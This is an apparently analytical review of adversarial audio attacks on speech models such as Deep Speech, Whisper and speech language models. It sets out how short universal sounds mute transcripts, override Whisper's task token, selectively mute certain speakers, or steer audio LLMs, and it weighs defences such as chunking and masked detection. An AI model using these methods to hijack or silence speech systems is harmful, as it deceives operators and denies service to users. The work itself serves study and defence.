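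The share of the recording that each unit takes in rises to 100% in the first transformer layer of Whisper's encoder, where attention lets every position draw on all 1,500 positions. The encoder has between 4 and 32 of these layers, depending on the model's size.

The direct reach also covers more than 2.3% of a short recording. If someone speaks for only 10 seconds, about 1,000 of the 1,500 positions represent padding, and the 34 positions make up 6.8% of the rest.

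### Four kinds of design

In a purely convolutional audio classifier, a sound can affect units only within a fixed distance in time. Suppose the classifier has six pairs of layers with 3-by-3 kernels, and each of the first five pairs is followed by 2-by-2 averaging, which halves both dimensions of the map. The formula gives the final units a receptive field 284 frames wide, or about 2.9 seconds, and a stride of 32 frames. With 64 frequency bands, each final unit's field covers all of them. In a 10-second recording, a 0.64-second sound can affect at most 11 of about 31 final positions in time.

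Recurrent networks pass information from one time step to the next. In Deep Speech, an earlier Baidu system, the first layer takes in one frame and 5, 7 or 9 more on each side, so its field is at most 19 frames wide. The next two layers don't widen it. The fourth is a bidirectional recurrent layer, which calculates two states at each step from the current input, one using the previous state and the other using the following state. Every position can therefore depend on the whole recording, but a distant frame's influence has to pass through each step in between. If each step kept 90% of that influence, about 0.5% would remain after 50 steps.

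Deep Speech also caps the output of its ReLU at 20 to keep values from growing out of control in the recurrent layer. Hannun and colleagues note that units rarely reach this cap, so it may have little effect on ordinary inputs.

The version of Deep Speech 2 with three two-dimensional convolutional layers takes in more of the recording before its recurrent layers. Its kernels are 11 frames wide, and only the first layer has a stride of 2 in time. The receptive field of a unit in the third layer is therefore 1 + 10 + 20 + 20 = 51 frames, or about half a second with the usual 10-millisecond hop.

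wav2vec 2.0, a transformer encoder from Facebook, skips the spectrogram and takes the waveform directly. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, give the kernel widths of its seven convolutional layers as 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the strides as 5 followed by six 2s. The receptive field is therefore

1 + 9 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 80 + 160 = 400 samples

or 25 milliseconds, with positions 20 milliseconds apart. A 0.64-second sound reaches 34 of these positions directly. Another convolution, 128 positions wide, then adds information about position. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) points out that this gives each transformer input about 1.25 seconds of context on either side. The sound now reaches 34 + 128 − 1 = 161 positions, still before any attention.

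Streaming models produce text while a person is still speaking, so they can't wait for the whole recording. A streaming version of Deep Speech 2 uses recurrent layers that run only forward in time, then a layer that combines each step with a small number of later ones. An added sound can therefore affect the model's output at every later step, but only at a few earlier ones.

Limiting past context narrows the receptive field further. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) ran HuBERT, an encoder similar to wav2vec 2.0, on a sliding window with 2 seconds of past sound and 0.4 seconds of future sound. A 0.64-second sound can then affect only the outputs from 0.4 seconds before it starts to 2 seconds after it ends, a span of 3.04 seconds.

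The table applies these figures to a 0.64-second sound in the middle of a 10-second recording. It gives the maximum share of positions the sound can affect, ignoring padding and any effect of rescaling the input.

| Design | Before recurrence or attention | In the final units |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional classifier described above | – | 35% |
| Deep Speech, 19-frame field | 8% | 100% |
| Deep Speech 2, three two-dimensional layers | 11% | 100% |
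| wav2vec 2.0 | 32% | 100% |
| Whisper | 7% | 100% |
| HuBERT with a sliding window | – | 30% |

### How much of the available context do models use?

Meng and colleagues measured HuBERT's effective context, the audio counterpart of the effective receptive field. They removed all sound outside a window around one position and checked how much the model's output changed there. It barely changed when the window included about 2 seconds on either side. They also measured gradients, much as Luo and colleagues did for images, and found that influence peaked at the centre and fell sharply with distance.

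Effective context depended on the task. In six-layer transformers with the same design, it was shortest for tracking pitch, longer for identifying phones (individual speech sounds) and longest for identifying words. HuBERT's upper layers had about the same effective context as the model that identified phones.

In the streaming test, removing distant context increased errors only slightly. A simple classifier applied to HuBERT's vectors misidentified 11.9% of phones with the full recording and 13.7% with the sliding window. The gap would probably be larger for words, which need more context.

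Meng and colleagues left Whisper for future research, so HuBERT's 2 seconds may not apply to it. Cho and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment in which they removed positions at regular intervals from the largest Whisper model. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On clean read speech, the rate was 4.3% with all positions. Keeping only every third position after the convolutional layers raised it to 16.2%, but doing so at the end of the encoder raised it only to 4.7%.

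Before attention, each position takes in 65 milliseconds of audio, so positions three steps (60 milliseconds) apart barely overlap. By the end of the encoder, each position's vector seems to share much of its content with its neighbours. Cho and colleagues conclude that the encoder spreads information across a local neighbourhood, and they cite earlier findings that its attention is mostly local. These measurements come from ordinary speech, but an attacker might be able to redirect the attention, as with image transformers.

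### How the vectors become text

Deep Speech and wav2vec 2.0 use connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, which assigns a label to every position. *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2017) lists 29 possible labels for English in Deep Speech 2: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. To get the text, the software merges repeated labels and then removes the blanks. If "–" represents a blank, "cc–aa–t" becomes "cat". A double letter needs a blank between the two letters, so "hel–lo" becomes "hello".

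Many label sequences can give the same text, so CTC adds up their probabilities:

P(text) = Σ (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)

The sum covers every label sequence that reduces to the text, and pₜ is the probability of that sequence's label at position t. Suppose there are two positions, and at each one "a" has a probability of 0.6 and a blank (–) has a probability of 0.4. The text "a" can come from "aa", "a–" or "–a", so its probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84.

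CTC therefore resembles segmentation more than image classification. The English speech in Amodei and colleagues' training data had about 14 characters per second, so 0.64 seconds covers about nine characters. An added sound can usually change text much further away only by changing the vectors there. Many systems also use a separate language model to favour likely word sequences, so a change to one word can affect nearby words.

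Whisper instead has a decoder, a second transformer that writes the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the decoder computes

P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

where yᵢ is the next token, h is the encoder's full output and c is a set of control tokens. The control tokens specify, for example, whether to transcribe or translate. The decoder attends to all 1,500 positions at every step, so an added sound can affect any word directly, even if the encoder has changed few of the vectors elsewhere.

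Each token also depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the text. The decoder predicts the length of the text too, because it stops when it produces a token that marks the end of the transcript. Whisper can also use the transcript of the previous 30 seconds as context, so a wrong word can influence the transcription of a later segment that doesn't contain the added sound.

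## What have short adversarial sounds done to speech models?

In published tests, a sound lasting about half a second has made one type of speech recogniser add a few false words and erased the whole transcript in another. Only attacks confined to a short stretch of time correspond to image patches, and many others spread faint noise over the entire recording.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) made universal noise of that spread-out type for Mozilla's version of Deep Speech. The noise lasted about 9 seconds, and they cut it or padded it with silence to fit each recording. They counted an attack as successful if the number of character edits to the transcript was more than half the transcript's length. Noise 32 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking, succeeded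 on 89% of new recordings. It also succeeded on 42% with a WaveNet-based recogniser, which has a different design. But because the noise covers almost every frame, it would reach every unit even in a network with very narrow receptive fields, so the experiment can't show how far a local disturbance spreads.

### A few words from half a second

An attacker who plays a sound near a voice assistant doesn't know what the user will say or when. Li, Wu and colleagues addressed both problems in *AdvPulse* (2020) with universal sounds lasting less than a second. During training they varied the delay between the sound and the speech, so the two didn't have to be synchronised. Brown and colleagues had pasted their image patch at random positions for much the same reason. Li and colleagues also shaped the sounds to resemble noises from the surroundings.

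Two years later, Guo, Wang and colleagues presented a rival attack called SpecPatch. They said a half-second AdvPulse sound could change how a single word was recognized, and a longer one could change two or three words at most.

Guo and colleagues targeted Deep Speech 2, a recurrent network that uses CTC. A half-second sound strongly affects its predictions for only a few time steps. When they trained such a sound to turn "close the window and curtains" into "open the door", the output settled on "open curtains". The end of the original phrase remained because the sound had too little influence there.

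A second attempt got further with an easier target, which was "open the door" followed by the speaker's own remaining words. Within 300 training steps, the sound made the model output this text. The false command lasted longer than the sound, so the recurrent connections carried some of the sound's influence forward.

One experiment measured how many words a short sound can produce, using 20 target sentences and a silent background. A half-second sound produced about four words, and a 0.75-second sound about six. With the ordinary training goal, even the longer sound produced fewer than two. People in the speech dataset spoke about one word per half-second. Since the background was silent, the test doesn't show how many spoken words the sound could override.

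The complete SpecPatch attack combines a half-second sound, which supplies the false command, with faint "mute" signals that make the network output blanks. Each mute signal is only one frame long, but they repeat throughout the recording. Guo and colleagues tested ten commands on 6,300 recordings each and counted a success only if the command was the entire transcript. The success rate averaged 93.8% and ranged from 86.5% to 100% across commands. These figures overstate what a short sound can do alone, because the mute signals removed the rest of the speech from the transcript.

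### One sound that silences Whisper

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained short sounds to make Whisper produce its end-of-text token first, which leaves the transcript empty. Each sound lasts 0.64 seconds and comes before the speech. The researchers capped its amplitude at 0.02, on a scale where the maximum is normally 1. Its energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so they expect it to sound like static.

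Each of eight Whisper models had its own universal sound, made using 2,864 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. The table gives the share of 2,939 other LibriSpeech recordings for which each model wrote nothing.

| Model size | Parameters | English-only version | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% |
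| Small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% |

A random sound in the same place had no effect, and transcripts still averaged about 18 words. The result therefore depends on the trained pattern, not on the delay or the extra noise.

The sound adds roughly a tenth to the length of the test recordings, which average about 6 seconds, and takes up only 2% of the 30-second window that Whisper processes. Unlike an image patch, which always hides part of the picture, it leaves the speech intact, so Whisper still receives all the speech it needs to transcribe the words.

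The attack also worked on other types of English speech without retraining. Raina and colleagues tried the same sounds on TED talks, BBC television programmes and short clips recorded by volunteers. Across these datasets and the eight models, the sounds muted between 92.4% and 100% of recordings.

### The recordings that escaped

The attack failed mainly on long recordings. For the multilingual medium model, transcripts made without the attack averaged 43.2 words for the recordings where it failed and 17.2 for those where it succeeded. For the multilingual tiny model, the averages were 74.6 and 17.8. The failure rates imply about 65 failures for the medium model and about a dozen for the tiny one, so the tiny model's average for failures is less reliable.

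Even in these cases, the sound removed much of the text. The average transcript shrank from 43.2 words to 25.0 for the medium model and from 74.6 to 11.0 for the tiny model. Nearly all the errors were missing words rather than wrong or extra ones.

Whisper's 30-second window may explain some of the tiny model's failures. At the average pace of the test recordings, 74.6 words take about 26 seconds, so some of the failed recordings may have run past the window. Whisper would then process the rest in a new window that doesn't contain the adversarial sound. The window limit is unlikely to be the main reason for the medium model's failures, since 43.2 words take only about 15 seconds.

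Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly the first token's probability responds to small changes in the added sound and in the speech. When the attack on the multilingual medium model succeeded, the average gradient was 3,371 for the added sound and 143 for the speech. When it failed, the averages were 314 and 803. In contrast, Karmon and colleagues had found that the most sensitive region of an image usually lay outside the patch, even when the attack succeeded.

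Raina and colleagues take this as evidence that a successful sound makes the model attend to it. However, they measured gradients, not attention weights, and in three of the eight models the average gradient was larger for the sound than for the speech even when the attack failed.

### How short, how quiet and how early?

Larger models needed longer sounds. When Raina and colleagues shortened the sound, the success rate dropped faster for the larger models and for the multilingual versions. At 0.16 seconds (evidently misprinted as "16seconds"), the attack almost never worked on any multilingual model. The researchers suggest that these models are harder to fool because they learned from more data, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of model size.

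Wong and Shen further tested how quiet and short the sound could be, using TED talks and the English-only tiny and small models. An amplitude cap of about 0.005, a quarter of the original cap (12 decibels quieter), was still effective. With that cap, a sound of about 0.4 seconds was enough.

They then inserted a 0.4-second sound at different points in the first second of the recording. The sound worked best at the beginning, although success also seemed to rise slightly around 0.2 seconds. They didn't test later positions, so it isn't known whether a short sound in the middle or at the end of a long recording could mute Whisper.

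In another version of the attack, Wong and Shen let the end-of-text token appear anywhere among the first few tokens. They hoped this easier goal would allow fainter and shorter sounds, and they report that a sound of about 0.3 seconds could still disrupt the output. At 0.64 seconds, the easier goal raised the share of muted recordings from 80.4% to 97.9% for the tiny model but lowered it from 94.8% to 22.5% for the small one. They say training on the small model hadn't converged, so its result may not be representative.

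Most of these figures come from a single run on a small part of the dataset, and Wong and Shen warn that they can't tell which values are outliers. For the tiny model with the original goal, they report a muting rate of 93.3% in one table and 80.4% in another. The settings may have differed, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about small differences along their curves.

They also tested simple defences on the tiny model. Mu-law compression, a telephony method that stores quiet sounds more precisely than loud ones, didn't weaken the attack. Filtering out high frequencies weakened it, and worked best with a cut-off between 6.5 and 7 kilohertz. This is hard to explain, because a lower cut-off removes the same frequencies and more. The researchers didn't retrain the sound to get past the filter, which would be a much harder test of the defence.

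### Where the muting sound stops working

The multilingual Whisper models can also translate speech into English. Raina and colleagues tested whether sounds trained to mute English transcription would also mute translation. The table gives the share of recordings for which the model wrote nothing.

| Multilingual model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
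| Base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

The sounds still worked almost every time on the tiny model but usually failed on the medium one. Raina and colleagues also report lower success for languages further from English. The figures support this only weakly, since Korean has the highest success rate for the small model and French has the lowest for the medium model. The test changes both the spoken language and the task, so it doesn't show which weakened the attack.

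No sound transferred between model sizes. A sound trained on the multilingual tiny model muted 0% of recordings on the base, small and medium models, and one trained on the medium model muted 0% on the three smaller models. Wong and Shen also found no transfer in either direction between the English-only tiny and small models. Image patches often transfer better. For example, the tutorial's pineapple patch transferred to DenseNet-121.

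Sounds trained on several models at once worked on only some of them. When Raina and colleagues trained on the English-only tiny and base models together, each sound muted only one of the two. A sound trained on the tiny, base and small models muted 98.4% of recordings on the tiny model and 99.1% on the base model, but none on the small one. When they added the medium model, the resulting sound worked on the tiny and medium models but failed completely on the base and small ones.

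Their explanation is that the end-of-text token has no natural sound. A word such as "zoo" sounds the same for every model, but each model may associate a different sound with a token that nobody speaks. To check this, they compared the token's vector with the vectors for ordinary words in each model. They expected that no single sound could mute two models if the token's position relative to those words differed too much between them.

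The sound trained on three models muted both the English-only tiny and base models almost every time, though by this measure they shouldn't share a muting sound. The difference between them was 12.1, about twice the limit of 6.3 under the researchers' rule. The idea may still be right, but this measurement doesn't reliably predict which models can share a sound.

### Making Whisper translate instead of transcribe

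A short sound can also make Whisper translate speech when it is set to transcribe. An attacker who supplies only audio can't change the control token that selects the task, so Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, trained sounds to override it in the multilingual medium model. They set Whisper to transcribe, played each sound before French speech, and checked whether the output was in English.

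The table gives the average probability that a language detector assigned to English. BLEU scores how closely a text matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

| Whisper's setting | Added sound | Amplitude cap | English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | none | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe | 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe | 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcribe | 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 |
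| Translate | none | – | 100% | 17.4 |

With the longest and loudest sound, the translations were about as good as those Whisper produces when it is set to translate. The weaker sounds worked completely on some recordings and not at all on others. A detector score of 42.9% therefore means that about 43% of the transcripts were in English, rather than that the typical transcript mixed the two languages.

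Switching the task seems to be harder than muting. A sound of the same length and loudness muted this model on 97.8% of LibriSpeech recordings but switched its task on only about 43% of French recordings. The strongest attack is also not very comparable to a small patch, because it lasts 5.12 seconds, or 17% of Whisper's window, and its amplitude cap is twice the largest value an ordinary audio file can hold. The high cap makes it similar to the image patches that Karmon and colleagues allowed to exceed valid pixel values. Raina and Gales increased the length and the cap together, so we can't tell from their results which change raised the success rate from 62.4% to 98.2%.

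The strongest setting also worked on German, Russian and Korean speech, with average English probabilities between 95.4% and 98.1%. But the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones, especially for German, where BLEU fell from 18.9 to 13.0. One cause was extra text, apparently because Whisper treated part of the added sound as speech. The output for 167 Russian recordings began with "however, it is clear that", compared with only one of Whisper's normal translations.

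### Speech language models

A speech language model connects an audio encoder to a large language model so it can answer questions about a recording or follow written instructions for processing it. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) tested two such models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, by placing universal adversarial sounds before the speech. Some sounds were designed to make the model return an empty transcript, and others to make it perform a different task from the one in the written instruction.

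The study also describes selective attacks, in which the sound mutes the model only if the speaker is of a particular gender or uses a particular language. The model should respond normally to other recordings. Such a sound can't work simply by drowning out the speech or making the model ignore everything after it, because the model has to process the speech for the effect to depend on the speaker's gender or language. An operator might overlook a selective attack more easily, since the system would still work for most users.

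All these attacks on Whisper and on speech language models were trained with full access to the target model. Because they needed this access, and because the Whisper attacks did not transfer between model sizes, they are a greater threat to models with public weights than to those available only through a company's servers.

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal attack that steers the encoder's output vectors towards a target and needs no access to the language model. This could matter in practice because developers often build new models around an existing public encoder.

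### Playing the sound through a loudspeaker

The Whisper experiments joined the sound to the recording digitally. A sound played in a room must also work despite echoes, background noise and the limits of the loudspeaker and microphone. Guo and colleagues trained SpecPatch to withstand such distortions, then played it from a smartphone one metre from a person dictating to another phone. They tested one false command, "open the door", ten times at each volume.

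The attack's success depended largely on how loud it was. Indoors, it succeeded in 40% of attempts when it was about as loud as the background noise and in 80% when it was 10 decibels louder. In a separate test with recorded speech, it always worked when it was as loud as the speech and never when it was 20 decibels quieter. When the attack and the speech were both very loud, success fell to 40%. Each percentage is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten attempts.

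These trials included the repeated mute signals, so they don't show what the half-second sound would achieve alone. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack has a short range, fails on very long sentences and is limited to recurrent networks.

Sounds played through the air can affect newer systems too. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* cites earlier research in which optimised background noise, played aloud, made audio language models follow malicious commands or give much worse answers. Background noise can last as long as the speech, so this research doesn't show that a half-second sound would have the same effect.

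## Does the receptive-field explanation carry over to speech models?

Guo and colleagues drew two different conclusions from the receptive-field argument when they designed SpecPatch. Unlike an image classifier, a recurrent speech recogniser makes a separate prediction at every time step, so they expected a short sound to change a few predictions and leave the rest almost unchanged. But each unit still takes in many audio samples. This gave them the idea for the mute signals, which place an altered frame in every unit's receptive field.

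If wide receptive fields explain the attacks on speech models, three things should be true:

- A short sound should change words that are far from it in the recording.
- The sound should work about equally well wherever the attacker puts it.
- Models that take in less of the recording should be harder to fool.

The rival explanation for images is that a few extreme values dominate. It adds a fourth prediction, that features or attention weights at the adversarial sound should be unusually large. A high attack success rate doesn't confirm any of the four predictions, because several causes could produce it.

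### What a local attack has to change

Guo and colleagues split the sum that CTC uses for the probability of a text to show why a short sound struggles. If the sound affects only the first K of T positions, then

P(text) = Σ (p′₁ · … · p′_K) · (p_K₊₁ · … · p_T)

where the attacker can change the factors marked with a prime but not the others. Suppose that every sequence for the target text needs a blank at ten later positions where the network gives blanks a probability of 0.01. Those ten factors multiply the total by 10⁻²⁰, however well the sound controls its own positions.

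This resembles labelling pixels, where a patch has to change each distant label separately. To empty the transcript of a ten-second recording with positions 20 milliseconds apart, an attack must make the blank the top-scoring label at all 500 positions. If the speech runs at 14 characters per second, the attack has to suppress about 140 characters. CTC also limits how long the text can be for an input of a given length. When Guo and colleagues gave the network only a short sound with nothing after it, training stopped with an error because there were too few positions to spell the target sentence.

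Whisper's decoder is closer to a pooled image classifier, because for each token it averages over all 1,500 encoder outputs, a step called cross-attention. If all the match scores are equal and a 0.64-second sound then raises those of its 34 positions by s, its share of the weight becomes

34eˢ/(34eˢ + 1,466)

The share starts at 2.3% and reaches one half at s ≈ 3.8 and 90% at s ≈ 6.0, even if the other 1,466 encoder outputs don't change. So narrowing the encoder's receptive field wouldn't be enough to protect Whisper, just as narrow fields give BagNet no guarantee while it uses a plain average. As in image transformers, though, having half the weight in one attention head doesn't mean controlling half the output.

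The decoder can draw on any part of the recording, but on ordinary speech it normally concentrates on a small part for each token. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a paper on timing the words in a transcript, relies on this. It uses the positions with high cross-attention scores to estimate when the speaker said each word.

### One decision can empty the transcript

The muting sounds of Raina and colleagues only have to make the model output the end-of-text token first. This takes a single prediction, however long the speech is. An empty transcript therefore doesn't show that the sound changed how the encoder represents distant words.

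Two details support the idea that the sound acts as an end signal. Whisper has a separate check for recordings without speech, and Raina and colleagues confirmed that this check never caused the empty transcripts. They also trained the sounds with timestamps off but tested them with timestamps on, which made Whisper produce a time marker before any text. The sounds still worked, so they don't require the decoder to be in exactly the same state as when they were trained.

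The recordings that were not muted are more informative about distant words, because the decoder continued past its first token. The table compares their transcripts with and without the attack. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Average words without attack | Words deleted | Words replaced | Replaced, as a share of words not deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, English-only | 78.5 | 79.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
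| Tiny, multilingual | 74.6 | 85.4% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Base, English-only | 50.4 | 61.3% | 2.5% | 7% |
| Base, multilingual | 60.2 | 81.3% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Small, English-only | 31.4 | 66.5% | 8.6% | 26% |
| Small, multilingual | 38.7 | 69.0% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Medium, English-only | 64.8 | 70.8% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Medium, multilingual | 43.2 | 43.8% | 2.9% | 5% |

In four of the eight models, more than 93% of the surviving words were unchanged. Many should have been wrong if wide receptive fields had carried a disturbance to every position. The other four models had more replacements, but some of these may come from the scoring, which can pair unrelated words when it aligns a short transcript with a long one. The numbers are also small, since the English-only tiny model failed on only about nine recordings.

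We would expect deletions from a sound that makes the decoder more likely to stop at every step. Raina and colleagues don't report where in the recordings the missing words were. If they were mostly at the end, the decoder probably stopped early, but if they came just after the sound, the sound probably hid the speech next to it.

The attack that makes Whisper translate French seems to reach further, because it changes the language of the whole transcript. But each token depends on the ones before it, so a single English word at the start could cause the rest to be in English too. That would fit the all-or-nothing results that Raina and Gales found with their weaker sounds.

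Blocking the end-of-text token at the first step and reading the decoder's output could separate these explanations. A correct transcript would mean that the sound had changed little besides the decision to stop, while a garbled one would mean that it had also damaged the evidence for distant words.

### Where the sound is, and how long the speech lasts

Whisper's encoder applies attention to the whole 30-second window, so an adversarial sound inserted at any point can affect the encoder's output for the entire window. In an appendix, Wong and Shen report muting rates for 0.4-second sounds inserted at eight points, the latest 1.5 seconds into the recording.

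| Start of the sound | Small model | Tiny model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 seconds | 80.4% | 63.9% |
| 0.1 seconds | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 seconds | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| 0.5 seconds | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 seconds | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| 1 second | 66.5% | 18.0% |
| 1.5 seconds | 4.1% | 91.2% |

Position made a large difference, which reach alone can't explain, but the pattern is too irregular to support a detailed theory. For the tiny model, Wong and Shen report 99.5% in one table and 80.4% in another for sounds of the same length and loudness, both placed at the very start. Differences of 20 points may therefore mean little.

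Each position seems to have had its own sound, trained for at most 45 minutes. A low rate may only mean that the training didn't find a good sound in that time, whereas a high rate proves that one exists. The 91.2% at 1.5 seconds is therefore the most informative figure in the table. A sound well after the start can still make the decoder stop before it writes anything, so the decoder's first choice can depend on later audio.

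The sound works better at the start, which fits the end-of-text account fairly well. If the decoder normally attends to audio near the beginning of the speech to choose its first token, it would also attend to a sound placed there. But this doesn't explain why the tiny model was so much easier to mute at 1.5 seconds than at half a second.

Muting fails mostly on long recordings, which is harder to explain if the sound acts as a single switch. Competition for attention would produce some difference of this kind. For the multilingual medium model, muted recordings averaged 17 words, which fill about 300 positions, and recordings that were not muted averaged 43 words, which fill about 750. For the sound's 34 positions to receive as much attention weight as all the speech together, their scores must be higher than the speech scores by ln(300/34), or 2.2, in the first case and ln(750/34), or 3.1,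 in the second.

That is a modest increase, so competition may not be the full explanation. The model may also assign a lower probability to an empty transcript when the speech is long, because it was trained on recordings paired with their text. In either case, the outcome depends on how much speech the sound has to overcome. The receptive field covers the full window for both short and long recordings, so it doesn't predict the difference.

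### Is the response to the sound unusually strong?

Raina and colleagues measured only gradients, not feature sizes or attention weights. In recordings that the sound muted, the average gradient was 24 to 583 times as large for the sound as for the speech, depending on the model.

The gradients varied widely between recordings. For the English-only medium model, the speech gradient averaged 123 with a standard deviation of 1,185, so a few recordings must account for much of the average. Raina and colleagues also plot two individual recordings. In the muted one, the gradient is high during the sound and drops suddenly when the speech begins. In the one the attack failed to mute, the gradient is lower during the sound than during the speech.

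The gradients show that the first token is sensitive to small changes in the sound. This would happen if the decoder attended mostly to the sound, but it could also happen if the sound produced features of ordinary size that point in just the right direction.

The muting sound's amplitude limit keeps it quieter than typical speech, so it can't start with extreme values as an image patch can. Any extreme values must therefore arise inside the network. Whisper's weights are public, so anyone could look for such values by comparing the encoder's vectors at the sound with those elsewhere and recording how much cross-attention the sound receives when the decoder chooses its first token.

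### How locally do speech models listen?

A speech model may have the whole recording in its receptive field and still use mainly nearby sound. In *Do End-to-End Speech Recognition Models Care About Context?*, Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues (2021) compared a CTC recogniser with one with an attention decoder. For each predicted character, they summed the absolute gradients in each frame, ranked the frames, and measured the stretch of time that held a given share of the total.

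The model with the attention decoder was sensitive to a wider stretch of audio than the CTC model. Changing the time resolution of its encoder or decoder made no difference, but adding an attention layer to the CTC model made it sensitive to an equally wide stretch. This suggests that attention widens the effective receptive field even when the model still outputs a label at every position.

The extra width didn't make the models better at recognising words. Borgholt and colleagues cut recordings down to one target word and a chosen number of words on each side, then checked whether the model still recognised the target. Both models did badly with no context and came close to their best with about three words on each side. At two words per second, that is about 1.5 seconds in each direction, close to the 2 seconds that Meng and colleagues measured in HuBERT. An attention decoder may therefore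 be sensitive to distant sound that it hardly needs. This would give an attacker more sound to manipulate, though Borgholt and colleagues didn't test attacks.

Attention in Whisper's encoder also seems to be mostly local. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) studied the tiny model, whose encoder has four layers, and found that most positions attend to their neighbours. Positions in the padding after the speech instead all attend to the point where the speech ended. EllenaR then restricted each position to attending only to the k nearest positions on either side. With k = 75, the model still transcribed a clip from a television show partly correctly, but it dropped the first words and turned "feeding even hotter wings" into "feeding, eating hot wings". With k = 10, the transcript was empty.

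A limit of 75 positions sounds like 1.5 seconds, but the receptive field grows from layer to layer. After four layers it is

1 + 4 · 2k = 601 positions

or 12 seconds, which would cover most of a short clip. Even k = 10 leaves a field of 1.6 seconds. The test shows that no single layer needs to look very far, but not that the encoder can manage with a narrow field.

In a comment on the post, EllenaR adds that about four of the six attention heads in each layer are local enough to work with k = 10. The other one or two carry information between distant positions. An attacker might need to influence only those few heads, so an attack on one part of the input could still affect distant positions in a mostly local encoder.

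*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) also replaced some of the encoder's final vectors with vectors computed from padding. Replacing the first second removed the first two words, and replacing half a second in the middle removed "answer hot questions". The rest of the transcript stayed the same. The decoder evidently transcribed each word from vectors close to the time it was spoken. But this test used one clip and harmless padding, and image transformers have shown that a model can tolerate missing or corrupted regions and still be fooled by a patch.

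*Time Shuffle* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested locality by cutting clips of spoken keywords into pieces and rearranging them at random. With three pieces, the accuracy of three keyword classifiers fell from 95.5% to 88%, from 86.3% to 81%, and from 99.7% to 98%. With five pieces, the first two fell to 72% and 73%, while the third stayed at 98%. In this respect the third classifier resembles BagNet, which is also insensitive to arrangement.

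For speech recognition, Deng and colleagues report a different test, which scrambles the sound inside each phoneme but keeps the phonemes in order. With each phoneme split into three pieces, the word error rate rose from 2% to 20% for a wav2vec model, from 2% to 24% for a Conformer, and from 2.9% to 47% for a third model. They describe the first result as keeping 81% of the original performance, but it is a tenfold increase in errors. Because the phonemes stay in order, the test provides little evidence about whether the models use distant context. It mainly shows that they can extract useful information from pieces of sound shorter than a phoneme.

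A speech recogniser that uses nearby sound to transcribe normal speech isn't necessarily safe, because it may still respond to an attacker's sound much further away in the recording.

### Limiting the context as a defence

A defender can restrict context by chunking or masking. *Bigger is not Always Better* (2023), a study of context in speech pre-training, describes chunking as a simple and widespread method for encoders. The model applies attention within each fixed stretch of vectors, called a chunk, and then joins the results. Other systems mask distant positions instead. The receptive field grows with every layer under a sliding mask, as in the Whisper test, but if chunks have the same borders in every layer, information never crosses a border, however deep the network is.

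If a system transcribes separate five-second chunks, a 0.64-second sound can overlap at most two of them. The text from the other chunks can't change, provided that the software also scales each chunk's spectrogram separately and doesn't pass text from one chunk to the next. The sound could still change the words in the chunks it overlaps, so splitting the audio would help with a long meeting but not with a two-second voice command.

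Chunks also remove useful context at their borders. Borgholt and colleagues' results suggest that about three words on each side matter. The loss needn't be large if the model trains with the restriction. *Bigger is not Always Better* cites a model trained with a mixture of full and chunked attention that recognized speech about as well as one with full attention.

Chunking the encoder alone isn't enough for a model with an attention decoder, because the decoder can still attend to the whole recording. The same study describes monotonic attention, which limits the decoder to a window of a few frames that moves along the recording. A muting sound at the start could still make the decoder produce the end-of-text token while the window covers that sound, so a secure system would also need a rule against stopping while speech remains.

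Masking the input, as PatchCleanser does for images, suits speech classification better than transcription. Deng and colleagues found that a classifier could still recognise "bird" after they scrambled the clip, but relied on different parts of the word. With this spare evidence, a classifier can still give the right answer when a mask hides part of the input. Transcription has much less spare evidence to draw on, because hiding one second of speech usually hides about two words.

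Masking could still detect muting. If each mask silences 1.28 seconds and the masks start 0.64 seconds apart, at least one will completely cover any 0.64-second sound. A ten-second recording needs 15 such masks. If the speech would normally produce some text under each mask, at least one masked copy of an attacked recording must also produce text. An operator could then flag any recording that produces no text when unmasked but some text under at least one mask. This would take 15 extra runs of the model and would reveal the attack without recovering every word.

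### An experiment that varies the receptive field

None of the experiments by Guo and colleagues, Raina and colleagues, or Wong and Shen changes the receptive field while keeping the rest of the model the same. Comparing Deep Speech 2 with Whisper doesn't help much either, because the models differ in output and training data, and the attacks on them had different goals.

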